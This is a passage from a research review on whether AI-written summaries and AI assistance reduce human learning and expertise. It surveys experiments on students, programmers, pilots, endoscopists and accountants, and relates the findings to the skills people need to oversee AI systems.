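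*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar result among undergraduates. Those who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged than before, but did worse on a test than those who used traditional methods. Rereaders in the earlier memory experiments also misjudged their learning. Overseers' impression that AI summaries keep them well informed is therefore weak evidence that the summaries do so.

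Only six of the pupils' 4,929 prompts questioned whether the model could be trusted. The pupils were teenagers studying well-known events for no marks, so they may have had little reason for suspicion.

### AI summaries against other short texts

In experiments by Karell and colleagues, people who read AI summaries recalled facts better than people who read human-written texts. In the first experiment, 193 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Half read a web article of about 500 words by labour historians at the University of Washington, and half read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both groups then answered factual questions. The second experiment had about 1,900 participants, chosen to resemble the US population. It added a second topic, the student protests of the Third World Liberation Front in 1968, and used Wikipedia articles as the human-written texts.

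Readers of the AI summaries scored higher in both experiments, by 0.48 standard deviations. That would put a typical reader of the AI text ahead of about 68 percent of those who read the human-written text. The advantage held across levels of income, education and digital literacy, and telling people that a model had written the text didn't reduce it.

The first experiment clearly favoured the AI summary. Karell and colleagues had ChatGPT write five questions based on the historians' article, then gave GPT-4o the questions and answers and told it to write an overview that would let readers answer the questions. The historians had written their article without knowing the questions. Karell and colleagues concede that this may be a best case for AI, though they note that the answers weren't all at the front of the summary.

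That objection doesn't apply to the second experiment, where Karell and colleagues asked for the summaries in an ordinary way and wrote the questions afterwards, using facts that appeared in every version. The advantage was just as large, so it is probably real. The researchers suspect it arose because the AI texts were easier to read, and the AI sentences did tend to be shorter than Wikipedia's.

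But neither experiment compared a summary with a source document. The historians' article was a short overview of the strike, and Karell and colleagues trimmed the Wikipedia articles to match the length of the AI texts. The experiments show that a language model can write a more memorable short account than people did, but not what readers lose by never seeing the records behind it. The questions couldn't have revealed such a loss, because they covered only facts that both texts contained. Daley and Rawson's test of main ideas had the same limitation.

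Participants also answered the questions immediately after reading. Nothing suggests that the advantage of AI summaries would reverse within days, as the advantage of rereading did in Roediger and Karpicke's work, but an immediate test can't show whether readers would remember a report for as long as an overseer needs to.

Karell and colleagues also had the model write versions with a conservative or a liberal slant. People who read these remembered the facts at least as well as people who read Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative version did slightly better than readers of the neutral one. This is good for recall but rather worrying for oversight, because the test asked only about facts. A reader who had absorbed the slant without noticing would have scored just as well as one who had recognised it.

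Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, also found that average comprehension was higher with AI summaries than with human-written ones. They asked 50 people with no medical training to read summaries of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments. For three reviews, participants read the plain-language summary that an author or editor of the review had written. For another three, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote them a personalised summary. Average comprehension scores were 9.03 with the human-written summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the AI summaries and 13 did worse.

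It isn't clear what caused the improvement. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped, though Chan and colleagues found no steady improvement within either half of the study. Asking questions could also have taught people something before they saw the summary. The 50 participants were those who completed every stage, out of 83 who finished the first. The researchers say they may not have isolated the effect of personalisation.

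Chan and colleagues also cite a larger evaluation, by Guo and colleagues (2025), that found the opposite. Its readers understood human-written medical summaries better than AI ones, although they rated the two about equally. In Chan and colleagues' own study, people's ratings of a summary's quality were almost unrelated to how well they had understood it.

The medical annotators who selected the questions for the comprehension test left out details of method because lay readers need them less. That is sensible for patients, but those are the details an overseer reviewing AI tests most needs.

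### AI summaries alongside the full text

Overseers could also read a source document and its summary together. Klopukh (2026) tested this with 273 psychology students in a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*. The students read six passages of about 900 words each, with five minutes per passage, and then had another five minutes with each one. One group reread the passage. A second group saw the passage beside a study guide written by ChatGPT. For a third group, the guide had 20 blanks to fill in from lists of options.

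Neither kind of study guide led to better scores than rereading, itself a weak way to study, on questions about details or on questions that required inference. Students enjoyed the guides more, though. The guide with blanks also helped with questions that matched the blanks, as the testing effect would predict, and made students less overconfident about how well they had understood the passages. Being less overconfident could help a reviewer judge whether they know a report well enough to sign off on it.

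Added summaries helped in other experiments. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking research, describes one by Yuan and colleagues in which students learning from videos did better on an immediate test if they also had an AI-written summary or an AI-made diagram of the ideas. In another, by Morita and colleagues, readers of digital stories scored higher when the stories came with AI summaries, especially ones made of images. These summaries may have helped where Klopukh's guides didn't because they were compared with having nothing extra, which is easier to beat than five more minutes with the text.

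None of these experiments suggests that a summary does much harm to someone who also reads the source. But people in a hurry may not read both, as the link experiment showed.

### Skilled readers may lose the most

*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding that bears more directly on overseers. Etkin and colleagues (2025) found that people who were already good at reading comprehension understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. They suggest that the summaries often left out details needed for a thorough understanding.

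This is consistent with the earlier finding that people who know a subject cope well with gaps in a text, because reading skill differs from subject knowledge. A skilled reader who is new to the subject can't fill the gaps from memory, and does well mainly by picking up details and connections that weaker readers miss. If the summary has removed those, reading skill helps less.

Many overseers facing a new kind of test are probably good at reading difficult documents but know little about the subject. If the result holds for them, capable reviewers would lose more from summaries than weak ones would, and an average across all readers could hide the loss. This is only one finding, though, and a summariser that kept the important details might remove the problem.

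### Why the results differ

| Study | What the AI text was compared with | Delay | Outcome | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | Web pages found through links | None | Self-reports, written advice, readers' ratings | 10,462 people, online and in the laboratory | Web pages better |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Taking notes on the same passage | Three days | Facts, comprehension, free recall | 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 | Notes better |
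| Karell and colleagues, first experiment | Historians' web article of about 500 words | None | Factual questions | 193 US adults | AI better |
| Karell and colleagues, second experiment | Shortened Wikipedia articles | None | Factual questions | About 1,900 US adults | AI better |
| Chan and colleagues | Expert-written plain-language summaries | None | Comprehension questions | 50 US adults without medical training | AI better |
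| Klopukh | Rereading the passage | Same session | Details and inference | 273 university students | AI no better |

What the AI text replaced explains most of the pattern. The AI text did well against other short accounts, made no clear difference when students also had the full text, and did badly against a set of web pages that people had to piece together. Etkin and colleagues' result also fits, since skilled readers in their study did better with the original text.

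The older textbook experiments, in which short versions taught the main points at least as well as full ones, fit this pattern less well, possibly because a chapter's author has already organised the material and readers have much less to piece together than in a web search. If that explains the difference, a reader may learn nearly as much from a summary of one well-organised safety report as from the report itself. Readers would lose more when an AI search combines a system card, an outside evaluation and some incident records into one answer, because they would no longer compare the documents and notice where they disagree. No one appears to have tested this directly.

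The experiments also measured different outcomes, and the choice of outcome favours one side or the other. Karell and colleagues asked about specific facts that every reader had seen, while Melumad and Yun looked at what people chose to write without prompting. AI users in the gardening experiments might have done well on a factual quiz. Melumad herself recommends language models for quick factual answers, and her concern is deep knowledge that people can apply more widely. Giving both kinds of test to the same participants would be easy and would show whether the two sets of results disagree.

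The studies also differ in how they handled time. Klopukh gave everyone the same number of minutes, and Karell and colleagues used texts of similar length. Melumad and Yun let people stop when they felt they knew enough, which is closer to how overseers work, and people with summaries stopped early. Stopping early could be a drawback or a useful saving of time, depending on what they do next.

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, school pupils and members of the public, reading about subjects for which they had no responsibility. None were overseers of AI systems. Overseers have more background knowledge and more at stake, both of which could protect their expertise. But they also read summaries week after week, whereas no participant did so for more than a few sessions. Experiments this short cannot measure the gradual loss that might follow from a year of accurate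 summaries.

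## Experiments on working with AI and then without it

People gain expertise by doing work as well as by reading, and researchers have run several experiments on what happens when AI does part of the work. They randomly assign people to do a task either with an AI tool or alone, then give everyone the same test without the tool.

These experiments are mostly relevant to the claim that people who rely on AI learn less. One also tested how well people could find faults in code, so it is also relevant to the claim about catching errors.

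### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, set out to measure the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research as a fellow there. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete, correct answer on request.

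Nobody could use AI on the quiz that followed, which had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered finding errors in code, working out what code does and understanding Trio's concepts. According to Anthropic's own account of the study, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

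The paper and Anthropic's account both report that the AI group scored 17% lower. That figure is a gap in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the published figures don't quite match.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors. The median was three errors without AI and one with it, and the extra errors often involved the Trio concepts that the quiz covered. To fix an error like that, a person has to work out what they have misunderstood about Trio. The debugging result is the finding closest to an overseer's job, since checking AI-written code is largely debugging. But the researchers hadn't planned to break the scores down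 this way, and with 26 people in each group the result needs repeating.

The participants also had little reason to learn Trio. They received a flat fee of $150, were told to work as fast as they could, and took the quiz straight afterwards. An engineer who will depend on a library for the next year might use the same assistant differently.

The pilot studies accidentally produced some evidence of how readily people turn to AI. In the first, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

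### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
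| Conceptual questions | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the assistant to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

By these figures, the 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. These averages don't establish that AI does no harm as long as people ask it to explain things.

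The data can't show that, because people chose how to use the assistant. A curious or able developer is likely to ask more questions, and would probably also have scored well without AI. Those 12 people should then be compared with the most curious and able developers in the other group, who may have scored well above 67 percent. If so, using AI lowered the question-askers' scores too. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 percent comes from two people.

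Still, the slowest group had the lowest scores, so spending longer on a task evidently doesn't guarantee learning. People who retyped the assistant's code also scored no better on the quiz than people who pasted it.

### Losing the assistant partway through

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first two, people solved fraction problems, and in the third they answered reading questions like those in the SAT, the American college admissions test. The AI group had a chatbot based on GPT-5 in a sidebar, and in the fraction experiments the chatbot already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

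| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Effect on solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group had lost many of its weakest members before the comparison began.

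Liu and colleagues fixed this flaw in the second experiment by screening people with three easy problems before anyone had AI. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples, so that both groups lost some help before the test. The gap in solving shrank to six percentage points, and the gap in skipping could have been due to chance. The second experiment's effect of −0.20 is the better estimate for fractions.

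The second experiment also shows that comparing people by how they chose to use a chatbot can mislead. People who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent, well above the control group's 77 percent. Having a chatbot but not using it is very unlikely to teach someone more about fractions than not having one. These 37 people were probably more able or more determined from the start, although the groups did not differ significantly on the easy screening problems.

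### Less skill or less patience?

The reading experiment is the most relevant to overseers. Each question gave two short texts and asked how one text's author would respond to the other text. In one of the final questions, the first writer was hopeful that self-healing concrete would lead to longer-lasting bridges, while the second explained that the healing seems to depend on contact with seawater. The right answer was that the first writer was too optimistic. A reviewer makes a similar judgement when deciding whether a test result supports a claim about a product.

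But the AI group probably just made less effort, since five questions with a chatbot are unlikely to make adults worse at reading. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, and the AI group's skip rate was seven percentage points higher. The extra skips alone could explain up to about half of the 13-point gap in correct answers. The researchers suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone starts to feel harder.

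A loss of patience could weaken oversight even if people keep all their knowledge. A reviewer who has just read nine summaries might give up on the method section of the one report they open in full. It is unclear whether the effect would last long enough to cause this, since Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after they had worked with AI.

### Putting a price on help

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to change how much people used AI by charging for it. They analysed results from 124 people who solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order from five clues. In the second of three rounds, two groups could ask a simulated AI to reveal where one object belonged. Each request cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other, and each point was worth 15 cents. A third group had no help.

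People asked for help an average of 6.67 times when it was cheap and 3.33 times when it cost more. In the final round, without help, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap help took longer, at about 112 seconds per puzzle. The group that had never had help took about 92 seconds, and the group whose help had cost more took about 87.

All three groups improved over the session. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 with expensive help and by 1.32 with cheap help. The evidence that cheap help slowed improvement is weak, because the difference from the group without AI passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, at the 10 percent level).

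Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. The number of requests didn't predict improvement. This fits Greengrass's view that what matters is whether someone attempts the reasoning before seeing the answer. However, the researchers didn't assign how long people worked alone, so the more capable puzzle-solvers may have waited longer to ask.

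### A chatbot that gives hints

Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the kind of help people got, which avoids the problem of people choosing their own patterns of use. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some used a chat interface similar to ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version, developed with input from teachers, that gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources.

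According to The Hechinger Report, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 percent worse on the test that followed. Students with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems than the control group and did about as well on the test.

The 17 percent here is a proportional drop, unlike the 17 percentage points in the Trio experiment. The loss was 0.19 standard deviations, about a quarter of the developers' loss.

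The two chatbots' different results show that an AI tool's design can affect learning, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the teachers' input. The tutor prevented a loss in learning but didn't improve it. Students misjudged both tools, according to PsyPost. Those with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their peers, and those with the tutor thought they had done better.

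### Experiments in which AI helped

In other experiments, people who had used AI did better once they no longer had access to it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had a link to an introductory text. A randomly chosen half could also use AI, and about two-thirds of that half did.

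On a test without AI straight afterwards, the control group got 56.3 percent of the questions right, and the group that had been given AI access scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher. On a longer test a week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead, again about 0.27 standard deviations. The essays the AI group wrote that day without AI were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

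Students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating could account for up to about a third of the immediate gain. Cheating is less of a concern for the test a week later.

Both groups spent about the same total time learning, but students with AI access spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. This may explain why the result differs from the Trio experiment. The developers' quiz tested understanding they would have gained by writing and fixing code, which the assistant took over. The students' test covered facts and concepts, which they had more time to learn because AI did some of the drafting. The students could also win money for correct answers, whereas the developers were told to hurry.

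Contractor and Reyes also divided the AI users by how they had used it. After a week, those who had used it to understand the topic were 0.29 standard deviations ahead of the control group. Those who had used it to do the work for them were 0.19 ahead, a lead that could be due to chance. Here too, the students chose how to use AI, but even those who delegated showed no sign of having learned less than the control group.

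Contractor and Reyes collected 22 estimates from 13 other experiments with students and report an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations on unaided tests. One of these experiments, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), found a gain of 0.41 on a programming test a week later. The collection leaves out studies of professionals and general online participants, so it excludes the experiments with developers and those on fractions and logic puzzles. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an older experiment with 274 people, in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for people who had no help.

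### No clear difference, and mixed results among professionals

Some experiments have found neither a gain nor a loss in learning. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, a teacher writing as rojasc compared 57 students over a semester and found that those with and without AI access did not differ significantly on supervised exams. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. In a study of 117 students, Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved students' essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

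The evidence on professionals is also mixed. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. A group with no average gain can therefore include both people who learned faster and people who relied on AI instead of learning.

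Yao's own study follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. It has no direct record of who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, programmers who showed more of these signs improved slightly more slowly on an open practice site, but there was no clear slowdown among those who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. Solving problems on the first attempt is also a sign of skill, so this is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

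### What the experiments can identify

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Aysa Fan, 2026; not the researcher behind the essay experiment) offers a way to sort this evidence. K₀ is what someone can do without AI at the start, and K₁ is what they can do without it after a period of use, so the change in ability is K₁ − K₀. A separate quantity, Y, is what they produce while using AI.

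Companies that provide AI can observe Y across millions of conversations, but they rarely test what users can do alone. Experiments do test this, but with far fewer people. The available data show much more about how people use the expertise they already have (the stock) than about whether they are forming new expertise. Fan calls this the "stock-formation gap". An organisation that counts how many reports its reviewers get through has the same gap in its data, because summaries would raise the count whether or not the reviewers were learning anything.

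Fan also distinguishes the conditions researchers assign from how people divide the work with AI. Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, and Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned access to AI, so they can show the average effect of access on their participants. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the design of the chatbot, so they can also compare designs. None of the experiments Fan reviewed controlled how much of the thinking each person did. The idea that AI harms learning when it does the thinking fits most of the results but remains unproven.

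Most of these experiments also provide more evidence about never-skilling than about skill decay. The participants in the Trio experiment were experienced programmers, but none of them knew Trio beforehand, so the AI group had no skill in it to lose. Finding out whether experts lose skills they have used for years requires evidence from workplaces.

### From doing a task to reading a report

Someone who reads an AI summary of a safety report is also letting AI do some of the work, but the Trio experiment probably overstates what they lose. Developers without AI learned partly because their programs failed when they misunderstood something. A reader who misunderstands the paragraph on page 143 of the invented report gets no error message and can keep reading. Reading the full report therefore provides less of this corrective practice, so a reader loses less of it by switching to a summary.

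The parallel is closer for overseers who used to do some of the analysis themselves, such as a reviewer who once went through an agent's logs, counted the failures and tried to explain them. If that reviewer now asks a model what went wrong, they skip the same kind of work that the developers skipped when they had the assistant fix their code.

The experiment by Contractor and Reyes involved reading, but it didn't test summaries either. Students in both groups had the introductory text, and only 17 percent of those with AI access asked ChatGPT to summarise it. Far more asked for explanations of concepts. The gains among students with AI access suggest that an overseer who reads a report and questions a model about it could learn more than one who only reads it. They are weak evidence about what happens when a summary replaces the report.

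The AI help in several of these experiments was also unusually reliable. The puzzle helper was always right, the chatbot in the fraction experiments had the solutions, and GPT-4o could write working code for both Trio tasks. People therefore had little to gain from checking the answers and little chance to learn from an AI's mistakes. Overseers will encounter more mistakes, and the ones they notice could teach them to be suspicious.

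## Skill loss among professionals at work

People who stop using a skill gradually lose it. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on people who had learned a skill and then gone without using it. Their accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of disuse, and their speed by 0.06. They lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months.

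The previous meta-analysis in a peer-reviewed journal was by Arthur and colleagues, in 1998. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, contains an earlier version of the new analysis. Tatel writes that past reviews agreed that longer gaps bring greater losses. But those reviews relied mostly on studies with gaps of days or weeks. In research on workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations across 111 results, but no clear linear relationship between loss and gap length.

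These rates don't transfer directly to people who check AI. Tatel counted only skills that involve physical movement, and excluded tests in which people recite a procedure or pick the right answer from a list. The people in this research also had little or no practice during the gap, whereas a reviewer who switches to AI summaries is still reviewing. Professionals who keep doing their job while a machine takes over part of it are a closer comparison.

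### Pilots who could still handle the aircraft

Aviation research has found that some job skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and work the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was abnormal.

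Airline pilots fly constantly, but computers do much of the work. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator to find out whether this has the same effect as not flying. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had trained without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, but only two still practised without both, even occasionally.

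The pilots' handling skills were mostly intact. When they had to abandon a landing, they kept to their assigned speeds better without the flight director (2 misses in 32) than with it (12 in 32).

The other half of the test measured thinking. The 16 pilots had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them ever practised. The researchers also faked three instrument failures after secretly disabling the usual warnings. Casner and colleagues found more frequent and more significant problems in this half. Almost everyone could tune the radio to a beacon, but pilots missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they hand-flew the computer's route on the same kind of airport approach, their average altitude errors were under 1,000 feet. A pilot who is nearly a mile too high or too low has probably lost track of the plan. "You have to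 build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they don't know how well any of them navigated when newly trained. All 16 had learned to navigate, though, so skill decay is the most likely explanation.

This difference is worrying for reviewers, because their job has almost no manual part. They have to keep in mind what the tests covered and notice when a result doesn't fit, usually with no alarm to prompt them. These abilities are close to the ones that faded in the pilots.

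But using automation may not be enough to cause the loss. Airlines expect crews to follow what the flight computer is doing, for example by roughly calculating where to begin the descent while the computer does the same. Casner and colleagues interrupted pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the mental tasks, and the researchers suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they stay engaged. The study had only 16 pilots and the link is a correlation, so perhaps the better navigators simply found the flight more interesting. If the suggestion is right, a reviewer who works out what the tests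 must have left out while reading a summary would lose less skill than one who just reads it.

### Endoscopists in Poland

The most cited evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Because doctors have to spot growths that are easy to miss, this research is relevant to the claim about catching errors as well as the one about learning.

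In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to do the job without AI.

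A drop of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients if AI caused it, but in a before-and-after comparison, other changes over the same period could be responsible. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier or more tired doctors might have found less.

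The patients may also have differed. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks such differences probably caused some bias. Zhou also notes that the study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

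With AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate was 25.3 percent, lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues infer that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI, because the unaided doctors in those trials have already got worse. Another possible explanation is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered the rate with or without AI.

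Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. The rate fell by 12 points at the clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, and by less at the two clinics with the lowest rates. The researchers acknowledge that unusually high figures tend to fall on their own.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

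Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable account, "skill reallocation", in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can focus on other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. The Polish data are compatible with this, since the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest change, and it does not show that doctors improved at anything. In a reply in the same issue, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described the study as "hypothesis-generating".

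A change of habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it could still do harm in the meantime. If AI lowered the Polish doctors' performance, being able to see when it was off evidently didn't restore it. A reviewer who knows that a summary is unreliable might likewise struggle to return to slower, more suspicious reading.

### Studies that found no loss

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial with a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

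| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Among the experienced doctors, chance alone probably did not hide a lasting loss as large as the one seen in Poland. The result for the less experienced group is less certain, because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

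Pedersen and colleagues think the results may conflict because the studies were designed differently. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any harm might fade after doctors stop using AI. But overseers will mostly keep using AI summaries, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

Another possible explanation is that AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians even while it was on, and people who get little from a tool may not come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also ignored the smallest polyps, so if using AI mainly makes doctors less alert to tiny growths, only the Polish study could have detected that.

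A Japanese study makes it harder to attribute everything to design. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI. As in Poland, these doctors worked both with and without the tool, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. However, the study covered only one hospital, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors' ordinary improvement over three years could hide some harm from AI.

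*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same study, cites a supplementary table in which doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group examined without it. The letter suggests that the tool may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths, though the study wasn't randomised, so the patients in the two groups could have differed. Similarly, a reviewer whose summary highlights twenty small issues may look less hard for a large one.

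The claim that AI makes experienced doctors worse at unaided detection is plausible but not established, since one study found a drop and two found none. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, similarly concludes that the evidence of harm doesn't show how large or lasting the harm is.

### Accountants without their software

The colonoscopy studies cover months or a few years, and the doctors worked without AI for part of that time. A Finnish research group, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), studied people who had relied on a system for much longer. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* describes an IT service firm whose managers dropped a program for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks long-lasting property such as equipment and its declining value. The program used no AI, and the firm's accountants had relied on it for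 more than a decade, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. When it was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They couldn't complete the work, and clients had major problems as a result, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues returned to the case in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), which describes a loop in which relying on the software made both the accountants and the organisation complacent. People then paid less attention to what the software was doing, to whether its output was right and to maintaining their own competence, and their skills eroded as a result. The paper warns that workers and managers may both fail to notice this.

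Of all the workplace evidence, this case most resembles the situation that worries people about AI summaries, because the work was mental, the tool was good and the staff were supposed to be able to judge its output. However, the researchers studied a single firm, which they chose because something had gone wrong there, and they had no scores from before the software arrived. Any accountants who joined later may never have learned to do the work by hand, which would be never-skilling rather than skill decay.

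The firm discovered the problem only because it gave up the software. Few organisations will take AI summaries away from their reviewers, so a similar loss of skill could go unnoticed for years. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that even after this experience, the accounting manager considered the software highly beneficial and thought the team had been caught off guard because it was complacent.

### What clinicians say about their own skills

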